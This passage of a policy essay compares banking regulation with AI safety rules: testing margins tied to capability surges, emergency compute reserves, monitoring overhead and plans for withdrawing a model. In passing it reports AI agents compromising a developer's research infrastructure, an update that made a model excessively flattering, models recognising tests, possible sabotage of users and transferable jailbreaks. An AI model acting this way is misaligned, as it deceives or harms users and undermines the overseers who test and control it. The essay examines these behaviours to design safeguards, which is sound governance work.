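If the 169 had been exactly on trend one month earlier, the trend would now predict about 170.2, and the gap would be 3.8. If it had been on trend three months earlier, the trend would now predict 172.5, and the gap would be 1.5.

Suppose a regulator borrows the Basel thresholds of 2 and 10 points and uses them to increase the minimum of 1,000 hours of independent testing from the earlier example by up to half:

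| Capability gap | Lead over the trend | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points or less | Up to about 7 weeks | 1,000 hours |
| 3.8 points | About 3 months | About 1,110 hours |
| 6 points | About 5 months | 1,250 hours |
| 10 points or more | At least 8½ months | 1,500 hours |

On these assumptions, a record score that beat the trend would add at most 11 per cent to the testing requirement, and possibly nothing. That might be too little, but nobody knows what the right thresholds are. The Basel Committee could check its thresholds against dozens of banking crises. An AI regulator could at least check how often past scores had exceeded the trend by 2 or 10 points, but that would show how unusual such a gap is, not how dangerous.

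The index is also limited as a trigger because it measures general ability. It might barely change if an AI model became much better at designing pathogens, so crossing a specific dangerous-capability threshold should increase the margin regardless of the index. A score based on released models would also miss internal ones such as Anthropic's Model 2. Developers would have to report scores for these, and an outsider would have to check them.

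A moderate reading could reasonably trigger requirements for more outside testing and longer waits between release stages. It would be a poor reason to ban a release outright, because a high general score does not show what the danger is. The changes would have to take effect automatically. If developers got a year's notice, as banks do, the best score would normally rise another 14 points before the requirement changed.

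### When would a regulator release the extra margin?

When a credit boom ends, borrowers repay or default, lending shrinks, and the extra capital has either absorbed losses or become unnecessary. AI capabilities do not shrink when the industry's progress slows. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so, and once its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.

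A rule based on the gap would release the margin anyway. Suppose progress permanently accelerates from 14 to 20 points a year. After one year, the best score is 6 points above the old trend, and the rule requires 1,250 hours. But as the regulator updates the trend to reflect the faster pace, the gap closes. The requirement returns to 1,000 hours, although AI is more capable than ever and still improving faster than before. The British credit trend rose gradually in much the same way.

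Mehta answers that the buffer concerns the rate of progress, not the level of capability, and that rules which relax during quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. The first point is partly right. Fast progress creates a danger of its own because testers, defenders and customers need time to learn what a new model does. They can catch up when progress slows, but they may not, so a regulator should release the margin only when there is evidence that they have caught up.

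For example, the extra testing for a new ability could end once outside testers had finished an agreed programme, developers had fixed the serious faults, and the ability had been in limited use for six months without new kinds of failure. Clean test results alone would not be enough, since models may recognise when they are being tested. The permanent requirements for a model of that size and capability would still apply.

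The other half of the banking rule, relaxing the requirement quickly in a crisis, would usually be a mistake in AI. Regulators let banks use their buffer in a crisis because the capital can absorb losses and keep loans flowing, but testing AI models less after a serious accident would not absorb any of the damage. An exception might be justified if attackers were using an AI model to break into hospitals. A regulator could then let approved security teams use a stronger model before it had completed all its tests. As with lending in a recession, the aim would be to keep something useful available when people most needed it.

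### The case for a permanently higher margin

The simplest alternative is to require more all the time. *A Static Capital Buffer is Hard To Beat* (Canzoneri, Diba and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a theoretical model where banks may make socially wasteful loans. In the model, the ideal requirement rises in some booms and falls in others, depending on what caused the boom, but a regulator would need to know every shock to the economy to set it. Simple rules that respond to the cycle, like the Basel guide, perform poorly, and a small fixed buffer can do much better. The model is simplified, but this result fits what regulators have done since the pandemic.

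The same reasoning applies to testing. Suppose half of all major AI models come out during surges. A rule that requires 1,500 hours of testing in a surge and 1,000 otherwise requires the same average as a permanent 1,250. If the regulator recognises every surge, the variable rule puts the hours where they are most useful. If it misses half of them, half the models released in a surge get only 1,000 hours, fewer than under the permanent rule. Missing half the surges seems quite possible, because the index is untested and there is no record of AI catastrophes.

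A permanent margin has drawbacks too. It can take up scarce testers' time on familiar products, and a margin that looks large enough today will become inadequate as AI models improve. The inadequacy is easier to fix, by making the requirement rise with the size and capability of the model, whatever the speed of progress. To reduce the burden on testers, a regulator could keep the permanent minimum moderate and add the temporary testing requirement only for abilities that are new to the industry. The first developer to reach such an ability would then have the most testing to do, which would slightly reduce the reward for being first.

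## What would a developer's compute reserve be for, and how large should it be?

A compute reserve would let a developer test, monitor or repair an AI model quickly, even when its other chips are busy. Nobody seems to have proposed a size for one. In the worked example below, the reserve comes to 15 per cent of a developer's compute, but changing a single assumption can change that to 3 or 33 per cent.

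### Thirty days of cash

The closest bank rule is the liquidity coverage ratio, which guards against a different danger from the capital rules. A bank can own more than it owes and still fail, if its depositors want their money this week and its borrowers have ten years to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *LCR20 Calculation* (2019) therefore requires enough liquid assets to survive a severe scenario lasting 30 days:

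liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%

Liquid assets are cash and things a bank can quickly sell for cash, such as government bonds. The bank cannot count assets it has pledged as collateral. Net outflows are the payments it would make in the scenario minus those it would receive.

In the scenario, the bank and the wider market are in trouble at the same time. Some depositors withdraw their money, some lenders refuse to renew their loans to the bank, and business customers draw on their credit lines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank loses 5 per cent of its 600 in household deposits (30) and 40 per cent of its 150 in company deposits (60), and pays out 10 through credit lines. The total outflow is 100, so if the bank receives 20 from borrowers, it needs liquid assets of 80.

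The committee says it is "entirely appropriate" for a bank's LCR to fall below 100 per cent in a crisis, because the liquid assets are there to be spent. But the bank must then tell its supervisor immediately, explain what went wrong and report more often, and it cannot know in advance how strict the supervisor will be. Investors who find out may take the low ratio as a sign that the bank is failing. A bank can avoid these consequences by hoarding its liquid assets and lending less, and the committee warns supervisors about the harm from "actions to maintain an LCR of 100%".

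The economist Charles Goodhart compared such rules to a bylaw that one taxi must always wait at the station. A traveller who arrives late at night finds a taxi, but the driver is not allowed to leave. Capital buffers have a similar problem, since many banks seem to have kept the capital that regulators released in 2020.

### What the chips would do

Stopping an AI model takes no spare compute, and in fact frees some. The reserve would pay for what has to happen next:

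- re-testing the AI model, to find out how far the fault extends
- closer monitoring of whatever the developer keeps running
- retraining or patching the AI model
- serving an older AI model to all users in the meantime.

OpenAI needed the first two in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. From then until 6 August, most of the compute in its training experiments with Astra-class models went to testing safety and security fixes, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

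OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check all text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Security, as well as chip supply, limited what OpenAI could run. In mid-August many Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not finished moving them to more secure environments, so idle chips elsewhere would have been little help. A compute reserve therefore needs its own version of the "high-quality" condition: the chips must be able to run the AI model in question, be somewhere secure enough for it, and not be promised to anyone else.

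Compute also differs from cash in that it cannot be stored. An hour of chip time left unused today is not available tomorrow, so while a bank can add up its outflows over 30 days, a developer has to plan for the busiest day.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 20 of them to serve customers. It finds a serious fault in its main model, withdraws it and moves all customers to the previous one. The older model needs 25 per cent more compute to do the same work, because it takes more attempts. The developer also starts monitoring all customer use, which takes extra compute equal to 20 per cent of the compute monitored. Everything in this example is invented except that 20 per cent, which is OpenAI's estimate from its internal training and evaluations. The overhead for customer traffic could be quite different.

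| Extra compute needed | Days 1–10 | Days 11–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the older AI model (25 units instead of 20) | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring (20% of 25) | 5 | 5 |
| Re-testing | 3 | 1 |
| Retraining | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 15 |

The reserve has to be 15 units, or 15 per cent of the developer's compute. Here is what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

| Changed assumption | Reserve needed |
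|---|---|
| The older AI model needs a quarter less compute than the new one | 3 |
| Re-testing takes twice as much compute | 16 |
| Retraining takes twice as much | 19 |
| Monitoring overhead is 40% | 20 |
| Customers use 50 units | 30 |
| The older AI model needs twice as much compute as the new one | 33 |

The size of the reserve depends mainly on how much compute the older AI model needs, because that requirement applies to every customer and also increases the compute needed for monitoring. An outsider can measure it by giving both AI models the same sample of work. A regulator could set the other assumptions as part of the scenario. A developer could hold a smaller reserve by agreeing in advance to ration heavy users, if those customers could switch to something else.

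The share of compute that goes to customers matters nearly as much. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving compute out of research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a developer's compute, while customers' share rises to 51 per cent. On the assumptions above, such a developer would need a reserve of about 30 per cent. Stopping all of its capability research would not free that much compute, so it would have to ration customers or keep chips idle.

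### What idle chips would cost

Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 gives some idea of what a reserve would cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on renting $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent the quarter before. That comes to about $9.8 billion. Keeping 15 per cent of this compute and infrastructure idle would mean paying about $1.5 billion a quarter for unused chips and giving up whatever they could have earned.

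Renting chips only in an emergency would appear much cheaper, but the chips might not be available. Thirty days of the same capacity at double the average price would cost about $1 billion, and the developer would pay this only in a quarter with an emergency. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that its suppliers, some of which build rival AI models, could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If a fault affected several developers at once, they would all be looking for chips in the same week, much as banks all look for cash in a panic.

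The better option is probably to use the reserve for work that can stop at short notice. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so it can use the reserve for research until an emergency. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers can reallocate large amounts of compute within days. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Other AI models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, which implies that the total allocated across those workloads fell by only about 2 per cent.

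The freed chips went largely to other experiments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the same figures as a measure of how little a restriction achieves, even inside a company that wants it to work. That goes a bit far, since the restriction was about security and was not meant to reduce total compute. But the figures do suggest that researchers will quickly find a use for any free chips unless a rule gives safety work priority.

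Interrupting research has drawbacks too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a developer that can take extra compute for safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better AI models. Which source is the better choice depends on how much customers would gain from those models. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also makes AI more capable. The simulation covers continuing research, not emergencies, and it assumes the chance of catastrophe at full speed rather than estimating it, but the finding about fixed shares is mildly encouraging for a fixed rule.

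A developer would also be reluctant to use its reserve, though for a different reason from banks, which worry about looking weak. Each time it declared an emergency, it would lose research time while its rivals kept working. A regulator could reduce the temptation to delay by listing events that trigger the reserve automatically, such as a confirmed break-in by the developer's own AI agents. Because a reserve that must always be kept full can't be used in an emergency, the regulator could also allow it to fall to zero, with a fixed period to restore it and no penalty for having used it.

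### Promises of compute, and how to check them

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its total compute would have shrunk, because a fifth of what it had in 2023 is a small part of what it has now.

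OpenAI's present commitments are less specific. It says it will keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but names no share. Its 20 per cent figure for monitoring, unlike the old promise, is an estimate of the extra compute needed, as a share of only the compute being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, points out that the company did not say how much of its total compute is monitored. If a tenth were, the monitoring would take 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

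Outside organisations are starting to assess AI developers from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four organisations, including METR, will assess the alignment of its AI models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could also examine its compute if OpenAI agreed.

Dean and Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, want developers to go further and log every job on every chip, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. With extra safeguards against cheating, Dean and Larsen think the error could be about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, an auditor could roughly confirm a reserve of 15 per cent, but could not distinguish a reserve of 3 per cent from none. The "idle" category in these reports would also be a poor measure of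 the reserve, because it includes broken machines and new ones not yet switched on, but leaves out compute used for research that could be stopped within an hour.

A drill would be a more direct check. The regulator could give a developer a day's notice to free 15 per cent of its compute and run a set test on it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sees hidden computing capacity as the way to defeat almost any limit on AI development. It is less of a problem for a reserve, because a developer has to produce chips to meet a minimum. The developer could still hide some chips to make its total look smaller, which would reduce the amount it had to free, so the auditor would have to count the chips too.

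### A reserve of money instead

In 2026 a former investment bank trader proposed that developers hold money in reserve, as a share of token revenue, which is what they earn from selling their AI models' output. The share would depend on the risk tier:

| Tier | Conditions | Share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI model | Mathematical proof that more than 80% of outputs stay within set limits | 1–3% |
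| General AI model, audited | Standard evaluations passed, thorough outside testing, some proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable "black box" | Reasoning nobody can verify, able to act autonomously | 20–35% or more |

If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue counted, the middle tier would require $0.85 billion to $1.7 billion for that quarter, and the top tier $3.4 billion to $5.9 billion. The trader offers the percentages only as an illustration. The aim is partly to make investors care about safety, because a developer with riskier AI models would have less money to spend or return to them.

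A developer can use money, unlike chips, to compensate victims, refund customers, pay outside investigators, and stay in business while its main product is off sale. An outside trustee can hold the money, and ordinary accountants can check it. Money also keeps its value, so a developer that put $5.9 billion into government bonds would still have it at the end of a quarter in which it didn't need the reserve. But the developer may not be able to buy chips with it on the same afternoon it needs them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and was still paying extra for compute at short notice.

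The tiers are the weak part of the proposal, because they bring back the judgements that an independent margin is supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide which evaluations are standard, what it means to pass them, and when outside testing is thorough. At the boundary between the upper two tiers, that decision would at least double the reserve. The share of proven outputs has problems too, although it sounds more objective. Most of what a chatbot writes has no precise specification to prove it against, and a developer could raise the share by counting many easy sums. The trader accepts that such proofs do not show that an AI model is aligned, and proposes that independent researchers produce or check the measures.

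Revenue is easier to verify than any of these, but a reserve of money based on revenue would require nothing for AI models that developers do not sell, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2. A compute reserve based on all the chips a developer runs would cover those models.

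## Could customers and society manage if an AI model were withdrawn?

Users can probably manage if a similar older AI model replaces the withdrawn one. OpenAI once made such a switch for all of ChatGPT in about a day. Moving to another supplier can take far longer. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's Claude, and reportedly kept using it in a war during that time.

Whether customers and society could manage without an AI model affects whether deployment thresholds work. Suppose a regulator thinks that leaving a faulty model online for another month would do 10 units of harm, but that switching it off would do 30 because hospitals and banks depend on it. The regulator will probably leave it online. If those users had fallbacks that reduced the harm from withdrawal to 5, the regulator would switch it off. A developer that can do the same calculation and expects no withdrawal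 has less reason to respect the threshold and more reason to get its model into essential services quickly.

Large banks were in this position before 2008. Their lenders expected governments to rescue them, because a collapse would have disrupted payments and credit for everyone. Lenders therefore had less reason to charge a large bank more when it took bigger risks, so large banks faced less pressure to limit their risks than smaller firms did.

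Fallback capacity costs money, and a regulator might be more willing to withdraw models on thin evidence if users have alternatives. That seems the smaller danger, since a mistaken withdrawal does little damage when users can cope.

### What banks' living wills revealed

After the financial crisis, American law required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills". Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously damaging the financial system. It must identify the bank's critical operations, show which subsidiaries and suppliers they depend on, and explain how those operations would continue while the bank sold or closed the rest.

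The early plans were poor. In 2014 regulators told eleven large banks that their plans relied on unrealistic assumptions, for example about how customers and investors would behave. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks. Wells Fargo's second attempt was still inadequate, so regulators temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies.

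The work was still useful because it exposed dependencies that banks had neglected. One subsidiary might own the computer systems that another needed to make payments, with no contract to keep them running if the parent company failed. Banks simplified their structures and wrote the missing contracts.

The bank failures of March 2023 raised doubts about whether authorities would follow such plans in a crisis. The Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse that would have turned many of its bonds into capital. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS with state guarantees. The finance minister argued that using the plan would have risked an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors such planning, later concluded that the plan had been ready to use. In the United States, regulators guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank,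 including those far above the insurance limit, although before it failed few people had thought the bank important enough to need this.

A plan for withdrawing an AI model could fail because officials don't dare to use a plan nobody has tried, or because it leaves out services that turn out to be essential. Mehta includes living wills among the bank tools that AI regulators could adapt, and proposes a special tier for "systemically important" developers, judged partly by how much other organisations build on their systems. A living will for an AI model should cover more than the developer's bankruptcy, because a financially healthy company might also have to withdraw a model overnight.

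### How financial firms prepare to lose a supplier

Financial regulators also have rules for keeping services running, whatever the cause of the disruption. British banks must identify their important services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption to the service that would not cause intolerable harm, usually stated as a length of time. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

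The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals more directly with suppliers. A financial firm that buys a technology service for a critical function must identify alternatives and have a tested plan for leaving the supplier. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service going during a transition period. This transition period helps if a supplier raises its prices, but not if a regulator has ordered an AI model offline because it is dangerous. For AI, the contract could instead require the developer to keep an older model ready.

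British financial firms increasingly need such plans. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that third parties supply 53 per cent of the AI systems that financial firms rate as most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of firms claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, against 77 per cent for those they build, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Most rely on their suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many of these products may be specialised tools that use no frontier model. But in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63 per cent of industry respondents had internal workflows built on outside foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier developers sell. OpenAI was the most common supplier.

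A single firm's exit plan is of little use if thousands of firms lose the same supplier at once. The UK therefore lets the Treasury designate critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms together. Regulators can require these suppliers to run scenario tests, report incidents and assess their own resilience (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

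None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Three of the cloud companies sell access to frontier models, but the oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU's first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, and none of them was a stand-alone AI developer either.

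The Treasury could add one, but would have to start well before an emergency. Linklaters describes a process of about six months, half of it for the company to respond. Designation would also leave much of the problem to customers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and hospitals are outside the regime.

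### The Bank of England's 2027 test

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that frontier AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also says AI is tying financial firms more closely together through "common technologies and providers". The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test.

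Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the scenario mainly in terms of sophisticated cyber incidents and how firms would respond and restore their services. Losing an AI supplier is a different danger. A bank might recover well from an AI-assisted attack and still not know how to work without the AI model that reads its fraud alerts.

The current test comes closer to simulating a withdrawal, since it supposes that a cloud provider fails. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the findings are due in summer 2027. Participation in these tests is voluntary. The Bank plans to invite companies it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers, and these could include AI developers.

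The Bank could combine the two dangers in a 2027 scenario. Attackers could use a widely available AI model against several banks, and the authorities could order that model offline while the banks were using it to repair their systems. The banks would then have to show that they could defend themselves without it.

### What happened when users lost an AI model

Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first frontier AI model approved for classified American government networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the technology's removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to the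 court's account as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon had no replacement ready for Claude when it called the product a risk to national security. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they depended on one software provider with no alternative. Jeans and Stone report that Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets, contained prompts and workflows that its maker, Palantir, had built with Claude. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military would keep using Claude in its campaign in Iran until it could phase in a replacement.

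Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other AI models by 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit. He said that the Maven work had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took roughly seven months, starting when the contract was about eight months old.

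Michael says the switch has gone well and Maven's users prefer the new models, though as the official responsible he had reason to say so. He also calls relying on one model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* had warned that people would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement made different ones. Expert users would be the most exposed, because they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

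A customer that replaces only the AI model may lose much of what made the old one useful, because that also depends on the surrounding software. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, where users of the Pentagon's general AI platform could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

Court rulings added to the uncertainty. The Pentagon had issued two designations, each under a different law. A judge blocked one in August (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)), and an appeals court upheld the other in September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). A developer would probably challenge a safety order in court too, and its customers would not know whether to start an expensive switch.

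This was also an easier withdrawal than many withdrawals for safety reasons would be. Claude still worked, and the Pentagon could use it during the transition. If the Pentagon had been leaving because Claude was sabotaging its users, every month of the transition would have been dangerous.

**The GPT-4o rollback.** On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default AI model, excessively flattering. The updated model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April as a stopgap, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had done well in automated evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for flattery, released it anyway.

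The replacement was quick because OpenAI still had an almost identical version and users did not have to change anything. Withdrawing a whole AI model proved harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. No safety order required the withdrawal, but a regulator that issues one should expect similar pressure even when a newer model is available.

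On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools to get around internet blocks increased. In their later, larger study, less experienced programmers produced more for a while, and experienced ones did less routine work.

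Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the closest of these cases to a regulator's recall, and the country evidently coped. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Programmers had not yet reorganised their work around it, and few companies had connected it to anything important.

### What a working fallback consists of

Fallback capacity can come from an older AI model, a second supplier or staff who can still do the work. Suppose a bank gets 6,000 fraud alerts a day. Its AI model clears 90 per cent of them and leaves 600 for staff, who could handle 1,200 with overtime. The bank has decided that it can tolerate a backlog of 10,000. All these figures are invented:

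| If the AI model goes offline | Alerts left for staff each day | Change in backlog each day | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 6,000 | +4,800 | About 2 days |
| Older AI model that clears 70%, ready at once | 1,800 | +600 | About 17 days |
| Rival's AI model that clears 85%, ready after 5 days | 6,000, then 900 | +4,800, then −300 | About 2 days |
| The same rival's model, ready after 1 day | 6,000, then 900 | +4,800, then −300 | Never reached |

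The rival's AI model is better than the older one, but it arrives too late if the bank needs five days to connect it. The bank could use the older model for those five days and then switch to the rival's. The backlog would peak at 3,000, and the staff would clear it in ten more days.

Both models leave some work for people. If the bank had cut its fraud team until it could handle only 600 alerts a day even with overtime, the rival's model would leave 300 more alerts a day than the team could handle, and the backlog would keep growing. A bank saves money by cutting staff whose work an AI model now does, so the number of staff available as a fallback is likely to shrink unless someone checks it. Staff also need regular practice, since a person who has not judged a fraud alert for two years will be slow at it.

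The bank would find out which row of the table it is in by rehearsing a withdrawal. It could switch off its main AI model for a few hours on a quiet day, and later for a full day without warning the team. The Pentagon might have discovered Maven's dependence on Claude this way before the dispute. The drills would do some harm, including a few missed frauds at the bank, so a hospital should start with tasks such as drafting letters before trying anything that affects treatment.

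### When the rival has the same flaw

A second supplier helps only if its AI model does not have to go offline for the same reason as the first. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick that gets an AI model to ignore its safeguards) that people discover in one developer's model but that also works on similar systems elsewhere. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely downloadable models, and the same strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models. They rarely worked on Claude 2, so the overlap in suppliers' weaknesses can vary a great deal.

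Suppose two suppliers each have an AI model with a 5 per cent chance of needing withdrawal in a given year. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both models need withdrawal in the same year is 0.25 per cent, or once in 400 years. If 40 per cent of the faults at one supplier also affect the other, that chance is at least 2 per cent, or once in 50 years.

Another developer's model may share the withdrawn model's flaws, because developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, and some train their models on answers from other developers' models. An older model from the same developer is even more likely to share a flaw, particularly one that began early in training. Models may also react alike without any obvious defect. British officials worry that AI agents used for trading could all respond to market stress in the same way and make it worse, according to Claims Journal's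 *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

A regulator should therefore have a rival's model tested for the same fault before sending users to it. Testing for a jailbreak might take hours. No reliable test exists for hidden misalignment, so essential services would need a fallback that does not use a frontier model, such as trained staff or simpler software.

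Rivals may also lack the computing capacity to serve the withdrawn model's customers. If the model served 40 per cent of all use and other developers served 60 per cent, the others would have to expand by two thirds to replace it. If their spare capacity equalled 15 per cent of their current use, they could take on 9 of the 40 points. Customers may all plan to switch to the same rival and use the same spare chips, and no customer can discover this from its own plan. A regulator could add up the capacity that all the plans require and decide in advance which customers get it first.

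### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict access to a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks the fines described earlier. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching further customers. A recall would be much more disruptive, because it also means taking the product back from customers who already have it or disabling it for them.

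The Commission would need good evidence to justify a withdrawal. It can demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a danger. The Commission may first hold talks in which the developer offers safeguards, and it can make these binding instead of removing the model. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can act faster in urgent cases.

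A developer that runs the AI model on its own servers could block European customers within hours. Some of them might get around the block, as people did in Italy. Customers elsewhere would still have access, and so would anyone who had already downloaded the model's weights.

The Commission would also need to know who depended on the AI model. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, which would be a good start for identifying the banks that did. DORA does not require this of hospitals, and a hospital may use the model through another company's software without knowing whose model it is.

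Exempting some users could make a recall manageable for some dangers. A hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patient notes could safely keep it for another month, behind the hospital's own access controls, if the danger is that the model helps strangers make weapons. But the hospital should be among the first to stop using the model if it may be sabotaging its users' systems.

The Commission could prepare for the second case by asking developers for a withdrawal plan before their AI models spread through essential services. The plan would list the main sectors that depend on the model, an older model each sector could switch to, and how long the switch took in the latest drill. Developers could run these drills with a small share of customers who agree to take part, perhaps in return for a lower price. If hospitals took three weeks to switch in a drill, the Commission would know this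 before it had to issue a withdrawal order, and could limit further sales to hospitals until they could switch faster.

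## Where does the comparison with banks break down?

The comparison is weakest for banking rules that use money to cover a loss or base their numbers on a long record of failures. It is stronger for rules that limit what a firm may do until an outsider has checked something. Mehta, who proposes the Basel-style buffers for AI, lists most of the important differences between the two fields and concedes that ratios that ignore these differences could give false assurance.

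### Harm that money cannot absorb

Each dollar of capital lets a bank absorb a dollar of losses, but no reserve can undo a death or restore control over AI agents that have permanently escaped it. This is a serious problem for the former trader's proposal that developers hold back a share of token revenue. It matters much less for minimum testing requirements and limits on what an AI model can access, because these work by preventing harm.

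A reader of the trader's proposal objected that banks hold capital because they expose the economy directly to financial losses, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The trader agreed that those dangers matter more, but replied that money is the part of the problem that policymakers can control. The trader also thought a reserve would work better than fines, because companies would not set money aside for fines they might never have to pay.

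Under this reply, the reserve would serve as an incentive rather than a cushion, but the incentive is weaker than it looks. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion that had to reserve 20 per cent of it would set aside $10 billion, but it would still own the money and earn interest on it. If it could have earned ten percentage points more by investing the money in its business, the reserve would cost it $1 billion a year, or 2 per cent of revenue. A developer might gladly pay that to release a risky product first. Policymakers also have more direct means of control, such as the European Commission's power to restrict access to an AI model.

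### What an auditor can check

A bank's assets always equal its liabilities plus its capital. Each loan on its books is also a debt on the borrower's, so an auditor can check the loan by writing to the borrower. An AI model's capability has no matching entry elsewhere. A model can become more capable because somebody connects it to a better tool, and two models that each fail at a task may manage it together, without anything else having to decrease.

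However, the accounting identity doesn't guarantee that a bank's assets are worth their recorded value. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts balanced, but the bank recorded many of its bonds at roughly the price it had paid. By the end of 2022, those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than that, a shortfall nearly as large as the bank's entire capital.

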